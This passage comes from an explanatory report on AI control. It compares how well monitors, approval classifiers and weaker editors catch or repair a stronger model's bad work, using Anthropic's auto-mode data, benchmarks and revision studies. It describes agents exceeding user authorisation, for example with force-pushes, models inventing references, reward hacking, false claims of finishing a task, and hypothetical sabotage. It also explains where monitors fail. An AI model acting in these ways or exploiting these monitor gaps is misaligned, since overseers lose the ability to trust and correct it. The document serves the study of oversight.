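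A developer could instead set the threshold in advance, using bad outputs collected or written for the purpose. Schirmer and colleagues describe two guarantees for this approach. The first limits the miss rate on average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn. A 5 percent limit requires at least 19 known bad outputs, even if the checker catches every one. But the developer has only one test set, and it may happen to be unusually easy. The second guarantee keeps the miss rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of possible test sets. If that share is also 5 percent, the developer needs at least 59 known bad outputs, again with no misses.

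Li and colleagues measured the effect of this difference. When they chose thresholds by the average loss on the labelled pairs, the combination of JEV and GPT-6 exceeded the permitted two-point loss in 40 to 50 percent of random draws, however many pairs they used. When they instead required a cautious estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the combination exceeded the limit in about 5 percent of draws with 96 pairs.

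A system can meet its target for average error and still miss the most serious errors. Kiyani and colleagues note that their guarantee covers the average over all outputs, not each kind of output separately. If 95 of every 100 bad outputs are honest errors and 5 are sabotage, a system can meet a target of accepting at most 5 percent of bad outputs while accepting every act of sabotage. To limit sabotage, the developer would have to set the threshold using only examples of sabotage, and the guarantee would hold only if real sabotage resembled those examples.

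## The approval classifier in Claude Code

Anthropic uses a two-stage check on live work in Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most of these actions. Users approved 93 percent of the requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stop paying close attention to such requests over time. In March 2026 Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

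At the launch, Willison (2026) noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 even if the agent ran on a different model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent could run on either Sonnet 4.6 or the more capable Opus 4.6, so the classifier was as strong as the agent or somewhat weaker. Sonnet 4.6 does a similar job to a trusted model, but it is not one in the sense used in AI control, because Anthropic did not choose it for being too weak to scheme.

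When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and looks for a safer way to continue. This differs from trusted monitoring, trusted editing and defer-to-trusted because the model that proposed the blocked action also writes the replacement. The user steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

### Three tiers of actions

Most actions never reach the classifier. The first tier consists of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the user's permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

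The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. Claude Code allows these without a check because users can review and undo them with version control. The third tier covers everything else, including most system commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. These actions go to the classifier.

Writing the online shop's download function would be a second-tier edit. If the agent left out the staff check, the classifier would never examine the code. It might block a later command to deploy the code, but only because the user had not authorised the release. Anthropic's figures therefore measure how well a model recognises dangerous actions, and are weak evidence of how well it would find a fault in code.

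### What the classifier reads

Claude Code shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. Anthropic did not want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision. When its engineers included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on their test set of overeager actions. They think a shorter record is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing.

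Showing the classifier only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly asked for, because its input no longer included the user's requests. These tests changed the error rates by changing the classifier's input, without using a stronger model.

The classifier can't always get the evidence it needs. If the user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier sees the name of the job but not the list, so it can't tell whether the agent picked the right one.

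### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The first stage answers with a single word, yes or no, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. By contrast, the second check in the previous section's Sudoku and mathematics experiments was different from the first and far more reliable.

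Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to do more than its user had authorised. It also used 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | False alarms, real actions | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
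| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were harmless, the first stage alone would have mistakenly blocked about 850, and the two stages together about 40. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 95 percent of the first stage's mistaken blocks.

In a long session, if every action were harmless, the first stage alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to start approving actions again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach the limit.

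The miss rates are much less certain. A 17 percent miss rate on 52 actions is about 9 misses, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The test set is small because it includes only real cases where the agent attempted something dangerous and someone noticed. Anthropic took these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

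### Why more reasoning raised the miss rate

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage has flagged, and it can either confirm a block or lift it. It can therefore reduce false alarms, but it can't reduce misses and may add to them. Even a perfect second stage would have left 6.6 percent of the overeager actions undetected, because the first stage had already allowed them.

The second stage lifted five or six correct blocks among the 52 real cases. That is a small number, but the same thing happened with the artificial attempts, where it lifted 39 of 982 correct blocks.

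Reasoning made the classifier more lenient, but it probably also improved the trade-off between false alarms and missed overeager actions, and Anthropic used the improvement to reduce false alarms. Under the equal-width formula from the shop calculation, the first stage has a separation d of about 2.9, and the two stages together have about 3.6. If Anthropic had instead used only the first stage and raised its threshold for flagging until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4 percent, the formula predicts that it would have missed about 41 percent of overeager actions, compared with 17 percent for the two stages together. With 52 cases, both values of d are rough.

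Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how rare overeager actions are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 checked actions are overeager (an invented figure). The first stage alone catches 93 of them and raises about 8,500 false alarms, or 91 for each one caught. Both stages together catch 83 and raise about 400 false alarms, or 5 for each one caught. The second stage therefore avoids nearly 800 false alarms for each additional overeager action it lets through, and it is worth having if that action does less harm than those false alarms. If overeager actions are ten times rarer, it avoids nearly 8,000.

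A false alarm in auto mode does little harm because the agent usually tries something else, so a high false-alarm rate is easier to tolerate than under defer-to-trusted. But repeated false alarms bring back the approval requests that auto mode was supposed to remove.

Anthropic says the main benefit of the two stages is lower cost. Reasoning about every action would also keep false alarms low, but it would be slower and more expensive. The first stage lets the system reason only about the small share of actions that look suspicious.

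### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, though the user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one.

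This may partly explain why the second stage lifted some correct blocks. A quick decision that leans towards blocking can be based on the danger alone. A model that reasons at length also looks for signs of permission, and the longer it looks, the more likely it is to find something that resembles permission. Anthropic did not test this explanation.

A stronger model might be better at judging whether the user consented to an action, since larger models were generally better at judging which actions were warranted in the humidifier experiments. But if a user says "tidy up the order database" and the agent deletes last year's orders, two careful engineers could disagree about whether the user asked for that. The conversation may not contain the answer in such cases, and asking the user would help more than switching to a stronger classifier.

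Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change they tried did more harm than good. In later documentation, Anthropic requires a user's approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Telling the agent that it may force-push is not enough. Claude Code also now checks for unsaved work before a command that could destroy it, and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the 52 actions since making these changes.

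Misjudging what a user has consented to is much less relevant to sabotage, since no user asks for a hidden fault. The 17 percent miss rate could be higher or lower than the rate for deliberate harm. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, and wrote in March 2026 that it did not see its models pursuing goals of their own in practice.

### Comparison with human approval

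In its March post, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all approval requests, but arguably worse for those who read every request carefully. In August the company made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports that decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

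Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers also gave the classifier the same commands.

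The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, so we can calculate how many both caught and how many neither caught.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to spot. Stopping every command that the classifier blocked or a tester refused would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

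Requiring both to object would have stopped only 137. Trusted monitoring works roughly this way if a human makes the final decision on everything the trusted model flags. The shop calculation assumed that the engineers never miss a fault. If they caught only 15 percent of the faults among flagged changes, monitoring with the stronger trusted model would have a safety of about 0.11 instead of 0.76. A better trusted model would then help little until the engineers caught more faults.

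The shop's engineers would probably do much better than that, because they would know that something had flagged each change. The testers saw the dangerous command in a stream of ordinary requests, with no warning. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users refuse only 3 percent of requests to approve an action, but 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of the refused plans surely reflect disagreements about design, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked less often. A small audit budget, spent only on flagged outputs, may therefore get more careful reviews than a large one.

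The study has other limits. Anthropic commissioned it and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. No group knew to look out for dangerous commands, so the study can't show how a careful reviewer would compare with the classifier. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

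The 89 percent also can't be compared directly with the 83 percent of overeager actions that the classifier caught in March, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic had changed the classifier in the meantime. The company does not report how many ordinary requests the testers or the classifier refused during the study, so part of the difference between people and the classifier could be that one was stricter than the other.

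Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing different or riskier work.

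### The current classifier model

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation as of September 2026, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. The agent can be one of Anthropic's stronger Opus or Fable models, so the classifier is often the weaker of the two. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, the classifier runs on the same model as the agent, or on an Opus model if the agent is a Fable model. When the two share a model, the classifier may also share the agent's blind spots.

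By November 2026, Anthropic also let users choose a different classifier model, and its documentation gives the older Sonnet 4.6 as an example. For many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's own requests, and the documentation does not name the model they use.

Anthropic has not published error rates by classifier model, either in the documentation or in its two posts on its tests, so the change from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 can't be used to measure what a stronger checker adds in real use. A test set of 52 actions would be too small for this comparison even if the rates were published. Anthropic would need about 370 dangerous actions for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 17 to 10 percent, or fewer if both models judged the same actions.

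Other companies with similar classifiers have not filled the gap. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send actions to a separate reviewing agent. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99 percent of the actions it receives, and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

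The makers of the code editor Cursor tried many models for the same job. Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that models that reasoned less were not always faster, because a model that struggled to understand the rules or the action could take longer and still reach a worse answer. The company chose a small model with enough reasoning to make clear decisions, but Gomes and McPeak give no error rates for the alternatives.

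A comparison has been published for a different kind of permission system, which decides which permissions an agent needs for a task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, against Claude Haiku, a far more capable one. In 21 percent of tasks, RoBERTa-large withheld a permission the agent needed, compared with 11 percent for Haiku. But when the researchers varied how readily each model granted permissions, Haiku was the better choice only if the system had to handle more than 84 percent of tasks automatically. Below that level, some setting of RoBERTa-large handled at least as many tasks with less risk from unnecessary permissions, so a developer who could accept less usefulness would have gained no safety from the stronger model.

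## Twenty-two monitors on the same test cases

Yang and colleagues compared a much larger group of monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the source of the miss rates in the shop calculation. They gave 22 models, 12 proprietary and 10 open, the same 3,010 records of AI behaviour and asked each model which records contained misbehaviour. Half of them did. Most of the models cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the test leaves out the most expensive models but covers the price range in which a developer would probably look for a trusted monitor.

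### Three kinds of misbehaviour

Every record of misbehaviour is paired with a benign record from the same task. The largest category, with 1,172 records, covers violations of safety rules and permissions. It pairs insecure code with secure code for the same function, and bad chatbot replies to harmful requests with the replies that people preferred. The shop's missing staff check would belong in this category.

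Another 962 records concern sycophancy and bias. The model gets a question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a user saying they are certain the answer is D. Yang and colleagues kept only cases where the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it.

The remaining 876 records concern specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how people will judge its work. In one example, a user asks for academic references and mentions that nobody will check whether they exist, and the model invents some. Two reviewers had to agree that each case was gaming rather than poor work.

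These cases are closer to sabotage than the wrong answers in earlier sections, but the researchers prompted for the behaviour or took it from existing datasets. None of it came from a model trying to evade a particular monitor.

### The order changes with the category

Yang and colleagues give exact rates by category for four monitors. Each cell in the table shows the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate, when the monitor answers only yes or no.

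| Monitor | Safety violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

DeepSeek-V3 missed the fewest safety violations, and Gemini missed the fewest cases of sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the safety violations but fewer than a fifth of the gaming cases. Strictness does not explain why the monitors rank differently across these categories. Under the equal-width formula from the shop calculation, GPT-4o-mini has the lowest separation of the four on safety violations (0.6), but it ties with DeepSeek-V3 for the highest on gaming (0.9).

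The mix of categories can also change which monitor looks better overall. Qwen3-14B missed 30 percent of all misbehaviour and GPT-4o-mini missed 36 percent. If each category counts equally, GPT-4o-mini does slightly better, missing 32 percent to Qwen3-14B's 34 percent. Developers should therefore weight each category by how much that kind of misbehaviour matters in their own work.

Among the 22 monitors, GPT-5-Mini had the fewest misses but the fourth-highest false-alarm rate, while the open model gpt-oss-120b had the fewest false alarms but the fourth-highest miss rate. Monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54), and many monitors did worse than at least one other monitor on both measures.

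The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary work, because many of the benign records contain the same hints and loopholes as the records they are paired with, and a chatbot reply that people preferred may still be a poor one. One small model, Qwen3-4B, raised false alarms on 51 percent of the benign chatbot replies but on 29 percent of the secure code.

### The order changes with the cost of errors

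Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the monitor to quote evidence for each accusation. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 7 percent of misbehaviour and raised false alarms on 58 percent of benign records. Qwen3-14B missed 20 percent and raised false alarms on 36 percent.

Suppose the shop uses one of these two monitors, has enough engineers to read every flagged change, and gets the same error rates as in the benchmark. Let b be the share of changes that are bad, and let a miss cost as much as M false alarms. The cost per change, measured in false alarms, is

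b × miss rate × M + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate.

Gemini is the better choice if b × M × (0.20 − 0.07) is greater than (1 − b) × (0.58 − 0.36), where b is the fraction of cases that are bad and M is the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm. In the benchmark, where half the records are bad, Gemini is better once a miss does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the shop, where 1 percent of changes are bad, a miss has to do more than 168 times as much harm. If each false alarm takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, a miss would have to do more harm than the loss of 28 hours of work.

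The shop could also do without a monitor, or have engineers read every change.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option for the shop |
|---|---|
| Below 45 | No monitor |
| 45 to 168 | Qwen3-14B |
| 168 to 594 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Above 594 | Engineers read every change |

This reversal depends on the prompt. When both monitors used the yes-or-no prompt, Gemini had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than Qwen, so it was better however the two errors are weighed. With that prompt, Gemini also matched the false-alarm rate of Qwen with the evidence prompt and had a lower miss rate (15 percent against 20). So a developer who can choose a different prompt for each monitor would have little reason to pick Qwen. Testing both monitors with one shared prompt can be as misleading as comparing two protocols at one shared threshold.

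For three of the four monitors, asking for evidence reduced misses and increased false alarms, much as lowering the threshold would. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, had fewer of both, and its separation rose from 0.8 to 1.2. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, likewise found that the best monitoring strategy depended on the monitor model.

### Size, family and training

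Within a model family, the larger model usually missed less but often raised more false alarms. GPT-5-Mini missed less than GPT-5-Nano but raised more false alarms, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with Flash-Lite. Llama 3.1 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on both measures. In one pair of DeepSeek models, the 7-billion-parameter version missed more than the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Size predicts a monitor's performance less well across model families than within one. Qwen3-4B had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with more than ten times as many parameters. Training also matters at the same size. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering missed much less than the ordinary version, though it raised more false alarms.

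General capability may still help a monitor make some distinctions. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable monitor is better at telling honest failure from reward hacking, where a model exploits the way a task is scored.

Yang and colleagues directly tested the effect of training by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on up to 153,581 labelled examples of safety violations and sycophancy. They left out specification gaming to see whether the training would carry over to it. The table shows miss rates and false-alarm rates on code.

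| Version of Qwen3-4B | Insecure code | Gaming in code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 59% / 29% | 49% / 35% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 0% / 3% | 86% / 6% |
| Fine-tuned on all the examples | 0% / 2% | 70% / 7% |

The training almost eliminated errors on insecure code, but the model missed more gaming than before. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training does not reliably carry over to unfamiliar misbehaviour.

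After training on all the examples, the model also flagged far fewer benign records, so part of the rise in misses comes from a stricter standard for flagging anything. But its separation on gaming in code improved from 0.4 to 0.95 on the equal-width formula. At a 7 percent false-alarm rate, the original model would have caught about 14 percent of the gaming, while the fine-tuned one caught 30 percent. Repeating the training on Qwen3-8B raised separation from about 0.3 to 1.7. These estimates are rough, and a developer could use the improvement only by getting suspicion scores from the model and lowering the threshold.

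The two models also allow a rough comparison between the effects of training and size. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model was much better than the smaller one at telling insecure code from secure code, with a separation of 1.3 against 0.3, but it was no better at recognising gaming in code. The models come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

Training can help even a very simple detector. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. Language models were poor judges of these claims, apparently because they relied on surface signs such as a confident closing message. Simple linear classifiers trained on the same kind of task detected the false claims better. A linear classifier can't scheme, so a developer can use one to improve detection without having to trust a more capable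 model.

A developer can also improve a weak model's judgments without training it. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* reports that letting a model reason before it judges substantially helped small and mid-sized models but made almost no difference to frontier ones. Averaging the scores of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. Averaging helps little if the two models make very similar judgments, which was common within some model families.

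### When the record does not contain the answer

Suppose the shop's customer-service assistant tells a customer, "Your delivery address is 14 Mill Lane." If the software has mixed up two customers' records, the address belongs to someone else, but the message looks the same. No monitor, however capable, can detect the mistake from the message alone.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows how much a monitor can achieve in cases like this. The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between the records that a system produces when it behaves well and when it misbehaves. TV is 0 if both kinds of behaviour produce the same records with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never produce the same record. For any monitor that reads one record,

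balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.3 and the shop accepts a 10 percent false-alarm rate, no trusted model can catch more than 40 percent of the bad outputs. If TV is 0, no monitor does better than flagging outputs at random.

A monitor can make mistakes because the record lacks the necessary information, because the monitor lacks background knowledge, or because it fails to use what it has. A stronger model may have more background knowledge and use the evidence better, but it can't recover information missing from the record.

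Xu measured these shortfalls with nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each monitor read a short exchange in which an assistant stated a personal detail, and decided whether the detail had come from another customer's data. When the right and wrong values were interchangeable, all nine models performed at chance, the best possible result. In other cases the wrong value was obviously the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program could identify all of these, but the models' average balanced accuracy was only 60.9 percent.

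More capable models did not do detectably better, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. More capable models might still close some of the remaining 16 points.

A monitor needs more evidence to judge the interchangeable values. The developer can repeat the request after changing the other customers' data. If the stated address changes too, it came from those customers' data. Xu tested this second run with and without a rule telling the monitor to compare the two values, and also tried giving the monitor the correct value from the customer's file.

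| Evidence | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs of the same request | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the correct value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

With only one record, the monitor had to predict the second run before applying the rule. Its predictions were correct 1.2 percent of the time, so they could not replace running the request again.

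A second run does not make every monitor reliable. Xu repeated the test on whether an assistant's verdict depends on the user's stated opinion. With two runs and a comparison rule, accuracy averaged 83.9 percent, but individual models ranged from 50 to 100 percent. GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on the customer-data task, did no better than chance. A developer would therefore have to test each trusted model on each property.

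The sycophancy category in *AutoMonitor-Bench* has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues ran the model with and without a hint to tell whether the hint had changed its answer, but the monitors saw only one of those runs. The monitors could still do better than chance because the sycophantic answers were all wrong, so solving the question gave a monitor useful evidence. A stronger monitor would solve more of the questions, but it still couldn't see what the model would have answered without the hint.

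### An ideal monitor and a limited one

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for monitors that read a model's written reasoning to predict a property of its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. The paper compares real monitors with an ideal one that knows exactly how the model behaves and has unlimited capacity. Reading the reasoning can raise the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the reasoning adds about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If I is 0.02, the increase is at most 20 percentage points.

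A real monitor can fall short of this ideal by wrongly predicting which output the reasoning will lead to. Anwar and colleagues call this the information gap, although the monitor may have the evidence and misread it. A monitor can also misjudge whether an output has the property in question, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, and a more capable monitor or more computation can reduce it. A developer therefore has a reason to want a stronger trusted model, though the reasoning itself limits how much a stronger model can help.

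To reduce the information gap, a developer needs a monitor that predicts the untrusted model well. A copy of the untrusted model would have no information gap, but the developer can't trust it. A much weaker trusted model may predict the untrusted model poorly, but training it on examples of the untrusted model's reasoning and outputs could help.

The developer can also make the reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models during training for reasoning that was closely tied to their outputs. They used the same 7-billion-parameter monitor throughout. Its accuracy stayed higher with this reward than without it, most clearly on programming and mathematics tasks.

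The missing staff check in the shop's download function is visible in the code, so a stronger trusted model is more likely to find it. The code does not show whether the untrusted model left the check out on purpose. The developer would need more evidence to investigate that. For example, they could give the untrusted model similar tasks under different conditions and see when the fault comes back.

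## Weaker models that correct or replace a stronger model's work

The monitors in the previous section only had to judge a record. Trusted editing also depends on how well the trusted model repairs work, and defer-to-trusted depends on how well it does the task unaided. The evidence on both comes from settings without sabotage. For repair, it comes from tests in which models revise one another's work, and for replacement, from companies that pass some requests from their best model to a weaker one.

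### Aligner, a small model that corrects larger ones

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to rewrite larger models' answers to be more helpful and less harmful. Each training example contained a question, an answer from an open model, and a corrected answer by GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat or a person. The researchers left answers that already met their standards unchanged. They first trained the small models to copy answers, which improved the final results. Ji and colleagues argue that correcting an existing answer takes less ability than writing a good one from scratch.

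They trained correctors of three sizes and applied each to the same 11 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. GPT-4 and human annotators then compared the original and corrected answers. Each score in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the 11 models. A score of 20 could mean 60 percent wins and 40 percent losses, so it does not show how many good answers the corrector made worse.

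| Corrector's parameters | Empathy | Dialogue summaries | Harmlessness (BeaverTails) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 66.6 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 4.5 |
| 7 billion | 82.5 | 55.2 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| 13 billion | 85.6 | 59.8 | 24.5 | 6.0 |

Larger correctors generally did better, but most of the improvement came between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The strength of the model being corrected mattered more than the size of the corrector. On dialogue summaries, the largest corrector scored between 59 and 99 when correcting the eight open models, 17 when correcting Claude 2 and 10 when correcting GPT-4. All three correctors made GPT-4's answers to the truthfulness questions slightly worse.

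The gains were large for empathy and summaries, where a rewrite can beat the original by being warmer or more complete. They were small for truthfulness, where making an improvement is closer to repairing a fault. The correctors also learned partly from GPT-4's corrections. A developer who trained a trusted editor this way on an untrusted model's corrections would let the untrusted model influence its own checker.

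Ji and colleagues also found a pattern in the corrector's internal activity that controls how much it edits an answer. By strengthening or weakening this pattern, they could make the corrector copy the answer or rewrite it heavily. A developer might use a similar control to make a trusted editor more cautious. *Stream Aligner* (2025), a follow-up, corrects one sentence at a time to draw out more of the larger model's own knowledge, so the corrector can be less capable.

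### Fixing and breaking code

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often revision fixed programs and how often it broke them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4 percent of 116 medium and hard programming problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 percent. One of the models then read each program, without being able to run it, and returned either the original or a changed version.

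| Author | Reviser | Failing programs fixed | Failing programs left failing | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 12 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 7 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

GPT-5.5, the weaker model on this test, lowered Opus 4.7's success rate to 82.8 percent. It broke more than ten working programs, so it would have lowered the rate even if it had fixed all ten failing ones. Opus 4.7 fixed no more of its own failures than GPT-5.5 did, but it broke far fewer working programs. Ten failures are too few to measure a repair rate well, since 3 repairs out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

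Xiang and colleagues read some of the revisions and found that the helpful ones tended to change one small part of the program, while the harmful ones often replaced a working method. For example, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct way of tracking the median of a moving window with one that failed. They did not count such rewrites. They suggest asking the reviser to decide whether a program needs changing before it writes anything.

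### Why flagging matters for repair

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a formula for when revision is worthwhile. If p is the share of outputs that are good before revision, c the share of faulty outputs that revision fixes, and γ the share of good outputs that it breaks, then

change in the share of good outputs = (1 − p) × c − p × γ.

Revision helps only if c, the rate at which the reviser fixes faulty outputs, is more than p / (1 − p) times γ, the rate at which it breaks good ones. Here p is the share of outputs that are good before revision. If 75 percent are good, c has to be more than 3 times γ, and if 95 percent are good, more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in models that revise their own answers.

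In the code test, GPT-5.5 fixed 30 percent of Opus 4.7's failing programs and broke 12 percent of the working ones. At those rates, revision helps if fewer than about 71 percent of the programs the editor receives already work. A trusted editor that would do harm by revising every output could therefore still be useful if it revised only flagged ones and the flags were accurate enough.

In Reitich's reanalysis of an earlier experiment, GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly. When it revised its answers without help, the number fell to 183. When the researchers had it revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, the number rose to 195, because GPT-4 fixed four of its nine errors and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

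Reitich also had two small open models solve 500 arithmetic problems. Working alone, Llama 3.2 got 83.8 percent right and Mistral got 34.6 percent. When given Llama's worked solutions, Mistral got 85.2 percent right, so a weak model that gives the final answer can preserve most of a stronger model's work. Llama's accuracy fell to 67.4 percent when it was given Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones.

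Extra material from a weaker model also made code revision worse. When Llama revised 357 of its own working programs, it broke 28. When Reitich also gave it material that Mistral had written to help, it broke 100. This is a reason for the online shop to test a trusted editor with the same notes and context it will receive in use.

### Revisers tend to follow the answer they read

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) is the largest and most recent test of weaker revisers. It formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model revised its partner's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, coding or reasoning.

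When the weaker model revised the stronger one's answers, accuracy fell significantly in 22 of the 48 cases, rose in 8 and did not clearly change in 18. On average, it fell by 1.6 percentage points. Significant drops were more common when the stronger model had a larger lead, occurring in 10 of the 13 cases where it led by at least 14 points but in only 12 of the other 35. In the worst case mentioned, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate in coding by 12 points.

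Zhang and Shrestha singled out the questions that the weaker model answered correctly alone but the stronger model got wrong. When the weaker model revised the stronger model's answers to these questions, only 17 percent of the final answers were correct. The weaker model usually kept the stronger model's error.

Stronger models also copied mistakes from the weaker models' solutions they were revising. One question asks how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama-3.1-8B stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it revised Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct upper limit of 31 but copied the list that ended at 29 and answered 10. On questions that only the stronger model could answer alone, its revisions were right 40 percent of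 the time.

This is a serious problem for trusted editing. The trusted model might be able to detect that a download function needs a staff check, yet return the untrusted model's function without one because the rest of the code looks competent. In defer-to-trusted, the developer can avoid the problem by not showing the trusted model the output it is replacing.

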